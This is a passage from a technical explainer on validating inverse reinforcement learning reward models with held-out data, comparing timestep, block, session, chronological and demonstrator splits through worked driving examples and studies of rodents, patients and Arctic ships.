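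The easiest check is to compare the model with a baseline that repeats the last action at the rate found in the training data. In the example above, this baseline scores −0.325. A reward model that scored −0.30 would look far better than chance, at −0.693, but would improve on the baseline by only 0.025 nats. A fairer measure of the reward's contribution is the difference in score on held-out trips between a model fitted with the last action alone and one fitted with both the last action and the reward. This may understate the reward's influence if people repeat actions because they want to, but it shows what the reward contributes beyond repetition.

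Researchers can also report scores separately for the timesteps at which the action changes. The repeat-last-action baseline scores −0.105 when the driver repeats an action and −2.303 when the driver switches. A model that captures why people turn should score much higher than −2.303 at the switches. Both sets of scores need to appear together, though, because a model that predicted a switch at every junction would also score well at the switches.

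A third option is to predict several steps ahead. The researcher gives the model the state at one moment, lets it generate the following steps by itself, and scores its prediction for a later action. The copier then has to rely on an action from several steps back. At ten steps, that older action improves the copier's score only from −0.693 to −0.687. Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they simulated walkers and counted their collisions with objects.

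Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) object in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* that earlier tests used the original driving data, in which future actions depend heavily on past ones. They took one-second openings from recorded drives in the Waymo Open Dataset and gave each opening several possible goals, such as turning left or going straight. A planner that simply extends its past motion can't reach all of them. Most of these invented goals have no recorded human action, so the benchmark can't produce a held-out likelihood and instead measures outcomes such as collisions and whether the car arrives.

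### Blocks, gaps and training on the past

Holding out whole trips is the simplest way to prevent gap-filling, but it isn't always possible. The goal may be to predict the rest of a trip that has already begun, or there may be only one long recording. In those cases, the researcher has to separate training and test decisions within a trip.

The first step is to hold out contiguous blocks instead of scattered timesteps. A researcher could cut a 50-decision trip into five blocks of ten and hold out one block at a time, so only the decisions at the edges of a block have a neighbor in training. A predictor that fills in each of the repetitive driver's actions from the nearest training decision on either side scores about −0.21 under the random 80/20 split, but about −0.51 on a ten-decision block from the middle of a trip.

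The edges of the test block still leak information, so the researcher can leave a gap on each side. In this design, called h-block cross-validation, the h decisions on either side of the block are neither trained on nor scored. The right h depends on how quickly the dependence fades. For the repetitive driver, the correlation between two actions k steps apart is 0.8 to the power of k, which gives 0.8 at one step, 0.33 at five and 0.11 at ten. With a gap of ten decisions on each side, the predictor scores −0.691, which is practically chance. But the gaps use up another 20 decisions, so only 20 of the trip's 50 remain for training.

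With real data, the researcher has to estimate how far the dependence extends in time. One way is to calculate residuals, by subtracting the model's predicted probability of an action from 1 if the driver took it and from 0 otherwise, and then correlate them at different time lags. But a flexible model can absorb the dependence, which makes the residuals look independent. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, therefore advise examining the raw data too and treating the range of the residual correlation as a minimum.

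Some dependence between timesteps doesn't fade with time. A driver who sets out late may be late for the whole trip, and an unrecorded destination stays the same from the first junction to the last. A gap between training and test data can't remove this correlation. A gap also doesn't prevent a model from copying the last action if that action is one of its inputs, because the model still receives it during the test.

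Blocks and gaps also let the model train on decisions made after the ones it has to predict. This is fine for filling in a lost stretch of GPS data, but an app that predicts the rest of today's drive won't have any later data to train on. The design that suits the app trains only on earlier decisions and is sometimes called leave-future-out cross-validation. On a 50-decision trip, the researcher might fit the model to decisions 1–20 and score 21–30, then fit it to 1–30 and score 31–40, then fit it to 1–40 and score 41–50. The first 20 decisions are never scored. The early fits have less data than the final model, so the average score is likely to be somewhat pessimistic.

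Garnier, Langhendries and Rynkiewicz (2022), in *Hold-out estimates of prediction models for Markov processes*, proved error bounds for choosing a model by its performance on later observations, even though those observations depend on the training data. Their proof assumes uniform ergodicity, which roughly means that the influence of the starting point fades at a steady rate, whatever that point is. The behaviour of a person who is still learning a route may not satisfy this assumption.

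### The evidence for blocking, and its cost

Roberts and colleagues tested blocks and gaps in simulations where they could compute the true error. In one, they simulated the abundance of a species on a 50-by-50 grid. Abundance depended on four environmental variables, whose values were similar in nearby cells. They trained random forests on part of each landscape and found the true error by predicting abundance in 99 other simulated landscapes.

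Random splits underestimated the error. Contiguous blocks gave estimates much closer to the true error, as did holding out one cell at a time with a buffer around it, the spatial version of a gap. The leftover correlation extended about 10 cells. A buffer of that radius was enough, but blocks had to be substantially more than 10 cells across, presumably because cells near the edge of a block still have close neighbors in training.

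The split also affected which model looked best. Roberts and colleagues simulated body masses for 50 species, with closely related species deviating from the overall trend in similar ways, and tested how often each method picked the correct regression model out of eight. Methods that ignored relatedness, including random splits, picked it in only 12–18% of simulations and usually chose a model that was too complex. Blocks and buffers based on relatedness did better. This suggests that a timestep split could favor a needlessly flexible reward model.

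Neither simulation involved time. Roberts and colleagues extend their advice to time series by analogy, treating them as one-dimensional maps. The analogy works for correlation that fades with distance, but time also has a direction, so holding out a block from the middle of a trip doesn't test forecasting.

Their tracking data from 43 elk are closer to recorded driving. The researchers modeled which habitats the animals preferred. The model seemed to perform outstandingly when they split the recorded positions at random, but its performance was notably lower and much more variable when they held out whole animals. The comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from neighboring timesteps, because the random split let the model train on both nearby positions and other positions of the same animal.

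Blocking can also make a score too pessimistic. If a researcher holds out the last ten decisions of every trip, the model has to predict arrivals without having trained on any. Roberts and colleagues saw this kind of problem in a study of where Douglas firs grow in western North America. Larger blocks forced the model to predict for climates less like those it had trained on, and its estimated accuracy fell. Accuracy kept falling well past 220 kilometers, where residual correlation had practically disappeared. The researchers doubted that unfamiliar climates were the main cause, and suspected instead that other influences on the trees, such as competition and disease, change across the continent.

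They recommend making blocks no larger than the dependence requires and assigning them so that every fold covers a similar range of conditions. In the driving data, a fold could combine early, middle and late blocks from different trips. They also accept that a random split may be fair for predictions about the same individuals within the same range of places and times. They therefore disagree with Rabinowicz and Rosset less than their general preference for blocking suggests.

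### When there is only one learning run

An animal learns a maze for the first time only once, so a researcher studying that animal has no second run to hold out. The researcher also can't treat early and late blocks as interchangeable, because the animal's early and late choices follow different probabilities.

James, Reynaud-Bouret and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Strategy inference during learning via cognitive activity-based credit assignment models*, with four rats learning to alternate between two feeders in a T-shaped maze. They compared six models of where a rat makes its decisions. In one, the rat plans its whole path before leaving a feeder, and in another it makes a new choice at every junction. Each model had a parameter for learning and one for forgetting between sessions. The researchers fitted these parameters to a rat's first 800 paths by maximum likelihood and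 scored the model on all the later paths.

Training on late paths and testing on early ones would have been much harder, because the models start with equal probabilities for the available actions and update them after each reward. A fit that began halfway through would need an estimate of what the rat had already learned.

The same model, in which the rat makes its decision at one particular junction, won for all four rats. Its narrowest win was by 7.25 nats in total, which makes that rat's later choices about 1,400 times as probable under the winner as under the runner-up. Even a ratio this large doesn't show that either model is right. The researchers also simulated rats that followed one of the six models, and their method identified the correct model more than 83% of the time in 21 of 22 cases and more than 67% of the time in the other. Recordings from the rats' brains counted against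 three of the models but did not clearly separate the winner from its closest rivals.

Daw, in a review that James and colleagues praise, advises against holding out data when choices depend on one another and recommends Bayesian model comparison. James and colleagues reply that Bayesian methods need prior knowledge that they didn't have. Aubert, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Model selection for behavioral learning data and applications to contextual bandits*, have since given the early-to-late split a mathematical basis. They agree that dependence between training and test choices rules out ordinary K-fold cross-validation. But if a researcher fits M models to the early choices and picks the one with the highest log-likelihood on the T later choices, then

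$$\mathbb{E}\left[H^2(\hat m)\right] \;\le\; \kappa\,\min_{m}\,\mathbb{E}\left[K(m)\right] \;+\; c\,\frac{\log T+\log M}{T}$$

Here m̂ is the winning model. K is a model's expected average loss in log-likelihood relative to the true choice probabilities, and H², the squared Hellinger distance, also measures how far the model is from those probabilities. The number κ can be anything above 1, and c is a constant that depends on it. Both expected values take the early choices as given. The bound means that the winner can't be much worse than the best model available, and that the allowance for chance shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the number of test choices. Adding more candidates loosens the bound only slightly because M enters only through its logarithm.

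The proof requires a model to predict each test choice using only what came before it. The model can take earlier test choices as inputs, which suits models that keep learning, and the researcher can refit its parameters to those choices. The guarantee applies to one individual's later choices, so a different model might better predict another rat's choices.

In both studies, the experimenters set the reward and wanted to find out how the individual learned. An IRL researcher wants to find out the reward, but would face the same constraint with a single recording of someone still learning a task. The later choices also have to include some mistakes, because if a rat has mastered the maze and every model predicts perfect performance, the models all get the same score.

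## What does holding out whole trajectories or sessions test?

The imaginary driving data contain 30 trips per person, so a researcher can assign whole trips to training or test, whereas a researcher with only one recording of an animal has to cut it. With whole trips held out, no test decision comes immediately before or after a training decision from the same trip. This trajectory split estimates how well a model predicts another trip by one of the 24 known drivers, on one of the six known maps, on a day when the researcher also recorded other trips by that driver.

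Each test trip shares its session with nine other trips. In a random 80/20 split, an average of 7.2 of those nine land in the training set, and the chance that none do is about one in two million. So for practically every test trip, the training set includes trips that reflect the driver's mood, fatigue and strategy that day. These trips also share the day's equipment, so a speed sensor that reads 5% high all afternoon distorts training and test trips alike.

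### How one day's mood affects the score

Suppose a driver takes the fast road with probability 0.9 on hurried days and 0.6 on relaxed days. The two kinds of day are equally common, and one session's mood has no bearing on the next. A model has one weight per driver and no information about sessions, so with enough data its prediction equals the driver's average rate over the training sessions. With three sessions per driver, it scores as follows:

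| Trips to predict | Sessions in training | Average score (nats per decision) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out trips from the same three sessions | All three | −0.541 |
| All trips from one held-out session | The other two | −0.598 |
| Trips from a future fourth session | All three | −0.585 |

The trajectory split overestimates performance on a new day by 0.044 nats because three sessions are too few for the moods to average out, and the training and test trips share the same chance mix of moods. The session split underestimates performance by 0.013 nats because it trains on two sessions instead of three.

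The size of the bias depends on the model. A weight shared by all 24 drivers averages over 72 sessions, which shrinks the bias to less than 0.002 nats. A model with a separate weight for every session would score −0.499 on held-out trips from those sessions, but it would have no weight to use on a new day.

A trajectory split is still the right choice for some purposes. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* (Meder, Sterf and colleagues, 2026) used one to compare models of how people search for rewards. Participants clicked on tiles in an 8-by-8 grid to collect points, and neighboring tiles tended to give similar amounts. Each round had 25 choices and a new grid. For each participant, the researchers held out each of the eight rounds in turn and scored the model on it by log loss. The experimenters set the rewards, so this isn't IRL, but a reward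 model could be scored in the same way.

This leave-one-round-out design suits the task. The grid changes every round, so a model can't gain by memorizing good tiles. Participants' earnings didn't depend on the round number, so there was little sign of learning across rounds that would make their order matter.

However, all the rounds took place in one sitting, and each patient was either on or off levodopa, a drug that makes up for lost dopamine. Medicated patients chose a tile they had already tried 16% of the time, compared with 3% for unmedicated patients. A held-out round shares the patient's medication state with the training rounds, so its score can't show how well the model would predict the same patient after the next dose.

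### Mice recorded for one night

The same limitation applies to a dataset that several IRL studies of animals have used. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2021) let two cohorts of ten mice explore a dark maze with 127 nodes. Each mouse had seven hours in the maze and made more than 100 runs from its home port. One cohort was thirsty and could find water at the end of one corridor.

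Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, modeled these mice with a reward that changes during a run:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s), \qquad \alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \epsilon_{k,t}$$

Each u_k is a goal map, which assigns a reward to every place in the maze, and α_{k,t} is that map's weight at time t. The random steps ε are small, so the weights change gradually. A mouse might start a run with a high weight on the water map and end it with a high weight on the home map. All runs share the same weights at a given time, so the model can predict a new run. Twelve seconds into a held-out run, for example, it uses the weights it learned for the same point in the training runs.

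Ashwood and colleagues held out whole trajectories. In a simulation with two true goal maps, they fitted models to 80% of 200 trajectories and scored them on the rest. Models with two and three maps did equally well, so the held-out likelihood couldn't identify the true number of maps.

In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues proposed that an animal switches abruptly between a few fixed rewards, which they call intentions. They also held out 20% of the labyrinth trajectories, and their model predicted those trajectories better than dynamic IRL did. The comparison somewhat favors their model, because they fitted it from ten random starting points and kept the fit with the highest test score.

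Other models let the animal's history influence its rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWIRL, in which the chance of switching between reward functions depends on where the animal is, and the reward can depend on the places it has just visited. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) presents a model that learns how much history matters. The paper reports a test log-likelihood of −0.65 on the labyrinth data, against −0.73 for SWIRL.

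Each mouse spent only one night in the maze, so no split of these data can test whether it would want the same things the next night. Ashwood and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to align the runs and reduce their variability, which left 200 runs from the thirsty cohort and 207 from the other. Zhu and colleagues used the same processed runs. These runs are unusually alike, so a held-out one is probably easier to predict than whatever a mouse does next. Ke and colleagues criticize dynamic IRL for requiring runs that are very similar or already clustered.

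The mice were also learning. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the mice mastered the route to the water, which takes six correct three-way decisions, after only about ten successes. The animals' knowledge improved in sudden jumps, which the researchers could date to within a few minutes. If a researcher splits these runs at random, the training and test sets both contain runs from before and after a jump. The score then measures how well one model describes the mixture, and a model fitted to the first hours could do much worse on the last hours.

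### Holding out whole sessions

A session split keeps everything recorded on one occasion together. It estimates how well the model predicts a person in the training data on another day, without having trained on that day's other trips.

Zhu and colleagues used this split for a second dataset, in which nine mice chose between a left and a right water spout. Only one spout gave water, and the rewarded side changed after a mouse had chosen correctly often enough. The mice completed 64 sessions, at least seven each, averaging about 87 trials per session. They call each session a trajectory and apply five-fold cross-validation to these trajectories, so no session has trials in both the training and test sets.

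The researchers first used the test score to choose how many past trials to include in the model's memory. The score peaked at three trials, and a longer memory produced overfitting. Models with several intentions then predicted the mice's choices substantially better than models with one. They settled on three intentions, partly because these were easy to interpret. Mice chose the correct spout 86% of the time under the intention called "exploitation", and 64% and 56% of the time under the other two.

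In the last step, they fitted a separate model to each mouse, starting from the parameters of a model fitted to all nine. In a procedure like this, the shared model's training data must also exclude the test sessions. Otherwise, information about those sessions can leak into the individual models through the starting parameters.

A model with switching intentions can't know at the start of a new session which intention the animal has. It can find out as the session goes on, and the held-out likelihood allows for this:

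$$p(a_t \mid \text{past}) = \sum_i P(z_t = i \mid \text{past})\;\pi_i(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here z_t is the intention at time t, and π_i is the policy under intention i. Before each choice, the model weights the intentions by how well they explain the session so far. In the moody driver example, a model that includes both kinds of day starts a new session by giving each a probability of 0.5. If nine of the first ten choices are for the fast road, the probability of a hurried day rises to 0.91.

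The algorithm Zhu and colleagues used for fitting instead estimates the intention at each moment from the whole session, including later choices. That works well for training, or for plotting when a mouse seems to have lost interest. But using those estimates to score held-out choices would leak the answers, just as inferring a driver's destination from the whole trip does.

### Any session or the last one?

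K-fold cross-validation over sessions sometimes trains on later sessions and tests on earlier ones, which can hide a steady change in behavior. Suppose a driver takes a shortcut with probability 0.50 in the first session, 0.73 in the second and 0.88 in the third. A one-weight model fitted to the first and third sessions predicts 0.69 for the second, and its score is only 0.004 nats below that of a model with the correct probability. The same model fitted to the first two sessions predicts 0.62 for the third, and its score is 0.176 nats below that of a model with the correct probability.

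The raw scores would give the opposite impression. The model scores higher on the third session (−0.541) than on the second (−0.586) because a driver who nearly always takes the shortcut is easier to predict. To detect a change between sessions, a researcher should compare the old model's score with that of a model fitted to some trips from the test session and scored on the rest.

In a chronological session split, the researcher trains on early sessions and tests on later ones. The score then depends both on how accurately the researcher inferred the reward and on whether that reward persists in later sessions. With the driving data, the researcher could train on everyone's first two sessions and test on the third, but this leaves only one test session per person. Also training on the first session alone and testing on the second would add evidence, but that test would have half as much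 training data.

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide a good template for the design in *Representing Short-Term Movement to Reveal Animal Identity and Learning Progress*. They recorded six rats learning a Y-shaped maze over five days, with three or four sessions a day. They trained a network to summarize three seconds of movement, then used the summaries to predict, among other things, which rat was moving and on which day. The splits apply directly to IRL, although this study doesn't use it either.

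For each rat and day, the researchers used the last session for testing, the one before it for validation, and the earlier ones for training. This gave 55 training, 30 validation and 30 test sessions, and each set included every rat and every day. The validation session separates the test session from that day's training sessions. The split is chronological only within a day, because the training data for Monday's test sessions include sessions from Tuesday onward. For a stricter test, the researchers trained on days 1–3, validated on day 4 and tested on day 5.

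They also used a split within sessions, with the first 80% of each session for training and the last 15% for testing. Under that split, the network's squared error in predicting the day was 39% lower than that from always guessing a rat's average day. With whole sessions held out, it was only 13% lower. When the network predicted the rat's proficiency at the task, the reduction in error was 28% within sessions and 20% for new sessions. Having less training data likely explains some of the decline, and the researchers averaged the errors differently in the two tests. Still, the results suggest that much of what identified the day was specific to a session. Individual rats remained recognizable for longer, with the network picking the right one out of six 84% of the time within sessions and 75% on the held-out fifth day.

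### Separating noise, changed preferences and learning

A model fitted to early sessions may predict later ones poorly because the person wants different things, chooses less consistently or has learned something. A single forward test can't distinguish between these causes, which a researcher needs to do to interpret the reward.

In a hypothetical example, a driver repeatedly chooses among three roads with Q values of 2, 1 and 0. In one scenario, the driver is tired in the late session, so η, the constant that multiplies Q in the softmax rule, falls from 1 to 0.5. In the other, the Q values of the driver's two favorite roads swap. The table shows the scores in nats per decision, assuming enough data for exact fits.

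| Model fitted to | Scored on | Driver is tired | Favorites trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early session | Early session | −0.832 | −0.832 |
| Early session | Late session | −1.087 | −1.253 |
| Early session, with η refitted | Late session | −1.020 | −1.081 |
| Late session | Late session | −1.020 | −0.832 |
| Late session | Early session | −0.893 | −1.253 |

The forward test shows a drop in both scenarios, so the next step is to keep the early reward and refit only the noise level. With a reward model that plans ahead, the researcher can do this by multiplying all the reward weights by one number and recomputing Q. They pick the number using some of the late session's trips and score the model on the rest. For the tired driver, refitting only the noise level does as well as refitting the whole reward.

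Refitting the noise level also improves the score considerably when the favorites trade places, even though η hasn't changed. The early reward is now wrong, and the model's errors are smaller when it relies on that reward less. So the improvement isn't evidence that noise was the cause. The researcher has to look at how far the score still falls below that of a full refit, which here is about 0.25 nats.

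Fitting a model to the late session and testing it on the early one helps confirm the diagnosis. For the tired driver, this model predicts the early session fairly well but the late session poorly, even though it was fitted to the late session. When the favorites trade places, a model fitted to either session predicts that session well, and the two models do equally badly on each other's sessions. Real changes will often combine the two patterns.

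Meder and colleagues' model has one parameter for how much a person values uncertain tiles and another, the temperature, for how random their choices are. Unmedicated patients valued uncertainty much more than medicated ones, but the average temperature didn't differ detectably. Because the model separates the two, Meder and colleagues could attribute the extra exploration to seeking out uncertain tiles rather than to random clicking. The model predicted unmedicated patients' choices less accurately, although it was still the best model tested for that group. The study compared different patients, but a researcher could compare one person's sessions in the same way.

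Dynamic IRL has no separate noise parameter. Ashwood and colleagues point out that the overall size of the weights determines how consistent the animal's choices are. If all the weights shrink by the same factor, the animal is choosing more randomly. Its preferences have changed if the ratios between the weights change.

Learning is harder to separate because it can resemble either of the other explanations. A driver who doesn't know a map may choose almost at random at first and more consistently later, as if the noise had fallen. A driver who discovers a shortcut starts using it, as if preferences had changed. Q depends on what the driver wants and on where the driver thinks each road leads, but in a standard IRL fit, the whole change appears as a change in the reward.

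In the driving data, everyone drives each map five times, which helps separate the effects of learning the roads from those of fatigue or a new taste for quiet streets. Learning should affect a driver's choices on a map according to how often the driver has been there. Fatigue or a change in taste should affect both familiar and unfamiliar maps in the same session. This comparison works best if the experimenter introduces some maps only in later sessions, because otherwise drivers' experience with every map increases over time.

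Researchers can also model the learning itself. *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning* follows 31 mice from chance-level to satisfactory performance on a perceptual task. It models the weights behind their choices as changing through a learning rule plus random noise. In a chronological split, such a model can forecast how the weights will change by the next session, whereas a pure random walk predicts no change on average.

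Researchers have begun to apply IRL to learning too. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) inferred how mice's internal rewards changed as they learned a labyrinth with cues, and their model predicted held-out actions. Accurate prediction alone can't establish that the mice came to want different things, because a mouse that has only learned what a cue means will also choose differently.

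## What does holding out demonstrators test?

A demonstrator split tests a model on people it has never trained on, whereas a split by trip or by session tests it on people whose other trips were in the training data. With the imaginary driving data, the score from a demonstrator split estimates how well the model would do on a trip by a 25th person on one of the same six maps. A traffic planner needs this score, despite the objections to holding out people in small studies.

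Since nobody has estimated a new driver's reward weights, the researcher also has to choose a forecasting rule, and different rules answer different questions.

### Three questions about a new driver

At its simplest, holding out drivers tests whether one reward, fitted to all the training drivers together, predicts a new driver. If drivers differ, a researcher can instead fit a distribution of reward weights to the training drivers and test whether it predicts a new one. A navigation company may care more about how fast a model adapts after a customer's first few trips. The researcher then uses those trips, called support trajectories, to adapt the model and scores it only on the customer's other trips.

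Each question has its own score for an action a in state s:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{one shared reward:}\quad & \log \pi_{\hat\theta}(a\mid s)\\
\text{a distribution of rewards:}\quad & \log \int \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,p(\theta\mid\hat\varphi)\,d\theta\\
\text{after support trajectories } D\text{:}\quad & \log \int \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,p(\theta\mid D,\hat\varphi)\,d\theta
\end{aligned}
$$

Here φ̂ describes how reward weights vary across people, for example by their mean and variance. The researcher estimates it from the training drivers. By Bayes' rule, the updated distribution in the last line is proportional to p(θ | φ̂) times the probability of the new driver's choices in D under weights θ.

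In practice, a researcher can draw a thousand sets of weights from the fitted distribution, solve the planning problem for each, average the resulting probabilities of the driver's action, and then take the logarithm. To include support trajectories, the researcher replaces the simple average with a weighted one, multiplying each draw's probability for the driver's action by the probability that draw gave to the support choices, then dividing the sum of these products by the sum of the support probabilities.

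A shared reward and a distribution of rewards can fit the same training choices equally well and still make different predictions. Suppose half of all drivers are cautious, so the safe route's Q value is 2 higher for them than the fast route's, and the other half don't care. Together they take the safe route 69% of the time, which a shared reward can match with a Q difference of 0.80. If the danger on the fast route triples, the cautious drivers' difference rises to 6 and they almost always take the safe route, while the others still choose at random. The true rate is then 75%, but the shared reward's difference also triples, to 2.41, which predicts 92%. The shared reward's forecast scores −0.69 nats per decision, about the same as chance, while the forecast averaged over the distribution of rewards scores −0.56.

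### Why borrowing a known driver's weights is worse than guessing

In the earlier example with two equally common types, a new driver could be either a cautious one, who takes the safe route with probability 0.881, or a hurried one, who takes it with probability 0.119.

| Forecast for a new driver | Average score (nats per decision) |
|---|---|
| Weight borrowed from a random known driver | −1.127 |
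| Average over both types | −0.693 |
| Same average, after one observed choice | −0.514 |
| Same average, after two observed choices | −0.455 |
| Driver's type known | −0.365 |

Borrowing a known driver's weight does worse on average than a 50–50 forecast, even though every known driver is a real example of how people drive. Each known driver's weight produces a confident forecast, and the log score falls more for a confident mistake than it rises for a confident success. Compared with a 50–50 forecast, borrowing from the right type gains 0.328 nats and borrowing from the wrong type loses 1.196. The two are equally likely, so the average loss is 0.434 nats.

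The same holds for any distribution of rewards. The average of several logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]\;\le\;\log \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

The left side is the expected score from borrowing one person's weights at random, and the right side is the score from averaging everyone's forecasts. So borrowing can't have a better expected score than averaging, whatever the driver does.

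One observed choice helps a lot. If the new driver takes the safe route once, the probability that the driver is cautious rises from 0.5 to 0.881. The forecast for the next safe choice becomes 0.881 × 0.881 + 0.119 × 0.119, or 0.79, which leads to the score of −0.514. Learning is this quick because there are only two driver types and they are very different. If reward weights varied continuously over several features, a model would need more support choices, including some from situations where people with different rewards act differently.

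Support and test trips from the same session also share the driver's mood that day. If the goal is to predict a customer's later trips, the researcher could use a held-out driver's first session for support and test the model on the other two. Scoring the model on the same test trips with 0, 1, 3 and 10 support trips would show how fast it adapts.

### Conditional and marginal likelihood

*Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (2018) distinguishes a conditional likelihood, which takes each person's hidden traits as given, from a marginal likelihood, which averages over the distribution of those traits across people. In the driving example, the hidden traits are a driver's reward weights, so the conditional likelihood suits forecasting another trip by a known driver, and the marginal likelihood suits forecasting a trip by a driver outside the study. The term "conditional likelihood"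 can mislead because it more often refers to a different method, in which statisticians remove the hidden traits by conditioning on summary statistics of the data.

The marginal likelihood of a whole trip is also different from a series of separate forecasts. For a trip, the integral covers all the decisions together, and the chain rule of probability splits the result into one term per decision:

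$$\log \int \prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(\theta\mid\hat\varphi)\,d\theta \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(a_t\mid s_t,\text{earlier decisions})$$

The equation treats the dynamics as known, as before. Each term uses what the earlier decisions revealed about the driver, so the model adapts during the test trip even without support trajectories. In the two-type example, a new driver's first three choices score −0.693, −0.514 and −0.455, an average of −0.554. Over 50 such choices, the average is −0.379, close to the −0.365 for a driver of known type. If the model starts afresh at every decision, the average stays at −0.693. Both averages are marginal likelihoods for a new person, so researchers have to specify whether the model updates within the trip.

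### Testing rewards on unfamiliar ships

In their study of Arctic shipping, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues compared a shared reward with one that adapts to each demonstrator. Their data cover 3,186 voyages over nine seasons, from 2016 to 2024. They trained on 134 vessels, used 20 others for validation and tested on another 41, so no test vessel appeared in training. For each test vessel, they set aside three voyages as support trajectories. Every model then predicted the same 62,127 decisions from those vessels' other voyages.

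The linear reward and the nonlinear, neural-network reward both use features of each grid cell, such as ice thickness, waves and distance to the destination. In a third model, another network condenses a ship's three support voyages into eight numbers, called the vessel context, and the nonlinear reward uses these as extra inputs. This model is a substitute for updating a distribution over rewards.

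| Model | Held-out log-likelihood (nats per decision) |
|---|---|
| Chance | −1.90 |
| Linear reward, same for all vessels | −1.76 |
| Nonlinear reward with vessel context | −1.62 |
| Nonlinear reward, same for all vessels | −1.49 |
| History-based network with no reward | −0.82 |

Results for the nonlinear reward without context show that the context model's 0.14-nat gain over the linear reward came from extra flexibility, and that vessel context reduced the gain. If the researchers had compared only the linear reward with the context model, as is common, personalization would have seemed to help. The ranking was the same whether they chose the support voyages at random or took each ship's earliest ones.

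The nonlinear reward beat the linear reward on 36 of the 41 test vessels, and most of its benefit came from avoiding extreme failures. On the vessel where the linear reward did worst, it scored −5.04 and the nonlinear reward scored −1.51. The nonlinear reward never scored below −2.28 on any vessel.

The history-based network, an LSTM, predicts the next move from the voyage so far. Its high score suggests that a ship's recent movements predict its next move much better than three of its other voyages do. Some of this is probably momentum, since a ship heading northeast will usually continue northeast. The network has no reward that a researcher could interpret.

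Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also tested the models on 168 voyages from later months. Of the 39 vessels in this split, 32 were in the training data and 7 appeared in no other split, so the split mostly tests whether the models can predict known vessels at a later time. The nonlinear reward scored −1.47, almost the same as its −1.49 on new vessels, and the models ranked in the same order on both splits. The shared reward has no weights for individual ships, so having a ship in the training data does little to improve predictions for that ship. The months also differ, so the small difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of familiarity alone.

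### Did the ships lack individual preferences?

The context model's poor result could mean that the ships had no hidden preferences that mattered, or that the model failed to find them. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues favor the first explanation. They described each voyage by its straightness, turning, average speed, variation in speed and time spent loitering. For each way of grouping the voyages, they divided the variance between groups by the variance within groups. The ratio was 2.45 for routes but only 0.83 for vessels. Among vessels with at least five voyages, only speed varied strongly from vessel to vessel.

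They also subtracted each route's average from its voyages, using 330 voyages on 82 routes. The overall ratio for vessels on these voyages dropped from 1.03 to 0.23. For speed alone, it dropped from 3.66 to 0.44. So most of the apparent differences between vessels were differences between the routes they sailed. Similarly, a driver may always take the highway only because they live next to it.

This check may remove too much. There were only about four voyages per route, and if one ship made most of them, subtracting the route's average also subtracts that ship's habits. The actions in the reward models also covered only direction, not speed, so even a real preference for sailing fast would have had little effect on the likelihood. The researchers say their result doesn't extend to models of speed.

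Their tests with artificial preferences give a stronger reason for caution. In one, they simulated ships that preferred either northern or southern waters. Even a model that knew each ship's preference beat a shared model by only 0.031 nats per decision, because the preference changed few of the choices. In the other, ships favored certain compass directions, and knowing this habit improved predictions by 0.133 nats. The context model still scored worse than the shared nonlinear reward (−1.60 against −1.48), and its eight numbers didn't distinguish the two kinds of ship any better than chance. Both tests used a single training run and ten test vessels, but they show that the method can miss individual differences that exist.

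Changing the context altered the reward 60% as much as changing the state and action did, but its eight numbers largely repeated vessel information already in the reward's inputs. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues therefore hid nine vessel attributes from all the models, which should have given the context something useful to add. The shared nonlinear reward still scored better, at −1.38 against −1.57 when averaged by vessel.

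In a repeat of the study in the ice-free Gulf of St. Lawrence, with 603 vessels and a single training run, the context model also scored worse than the shared nonlinear reward. When the researchers ran the original code for the context model, it scored −1.29, better than any other IRL model they tried, but this is not good evidence that vessel context helps. That code also trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions directly, and a network trained only to imitate them scored −1.26.

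Together, these results are good evidence that this kind of personalization doesn't improve predictions of Arctic ships' routes, but weaker evidence that all captains want the same things.

### Using known traits of a new person

A researcher may know a new driver's age or type of car but nothing about the driver's past trips. A model can use these traits without support trajectories, but they are of little use in a linear reward. The driver's age is the same throughout a trip, so it adds the same amount to the reward at every timestep. Age therefore can't affect the driver's predicted preference for quiet streets over busy ones unless the model includes a product of age and traffic, or is nonlinear.

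Vaidheeswaran and colleagues go further and argue that such a constant cancels out completely. This is true if every choice leads to the same number of further timesteps. But in their model, a ship stops collecting reward at its destination, so a constant reward per timestep affects whether it is worth arriving early. This may be why the linear reward's score fell from −1.76 to −1.90 when they removed the vessel attributes.

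### Three measures, three rankings

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also used the rewards to generate complete routes between held-out pairs of starting points and destinations. They compared these with the real routes using the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point on one route to the nearest point on the other. In a third test, they fixed each reward, trained an artificial navigator on it from scratch, and counted how often the navigator reached its destination.

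| Reward | Held-out log-likelihood | Generated routes | New navigator reaches destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1.76 | 46 km from the real route, 0.77 times its length | 17.5% |
| Nonlinear | −1.49 | 12–14 times too long | 59.1% |
| Nonlinear with vessel context | −1.62 | 12–14 times too long | 59.2% |

Random moves reached the destination 8.9% of the time. The linear reward had the worst likelihood but the most realistic routes, although the plotted routes followed the right corridor without ending at the destination. The vessel context lowered the likelihood but did not change how often the new navigator arrived.

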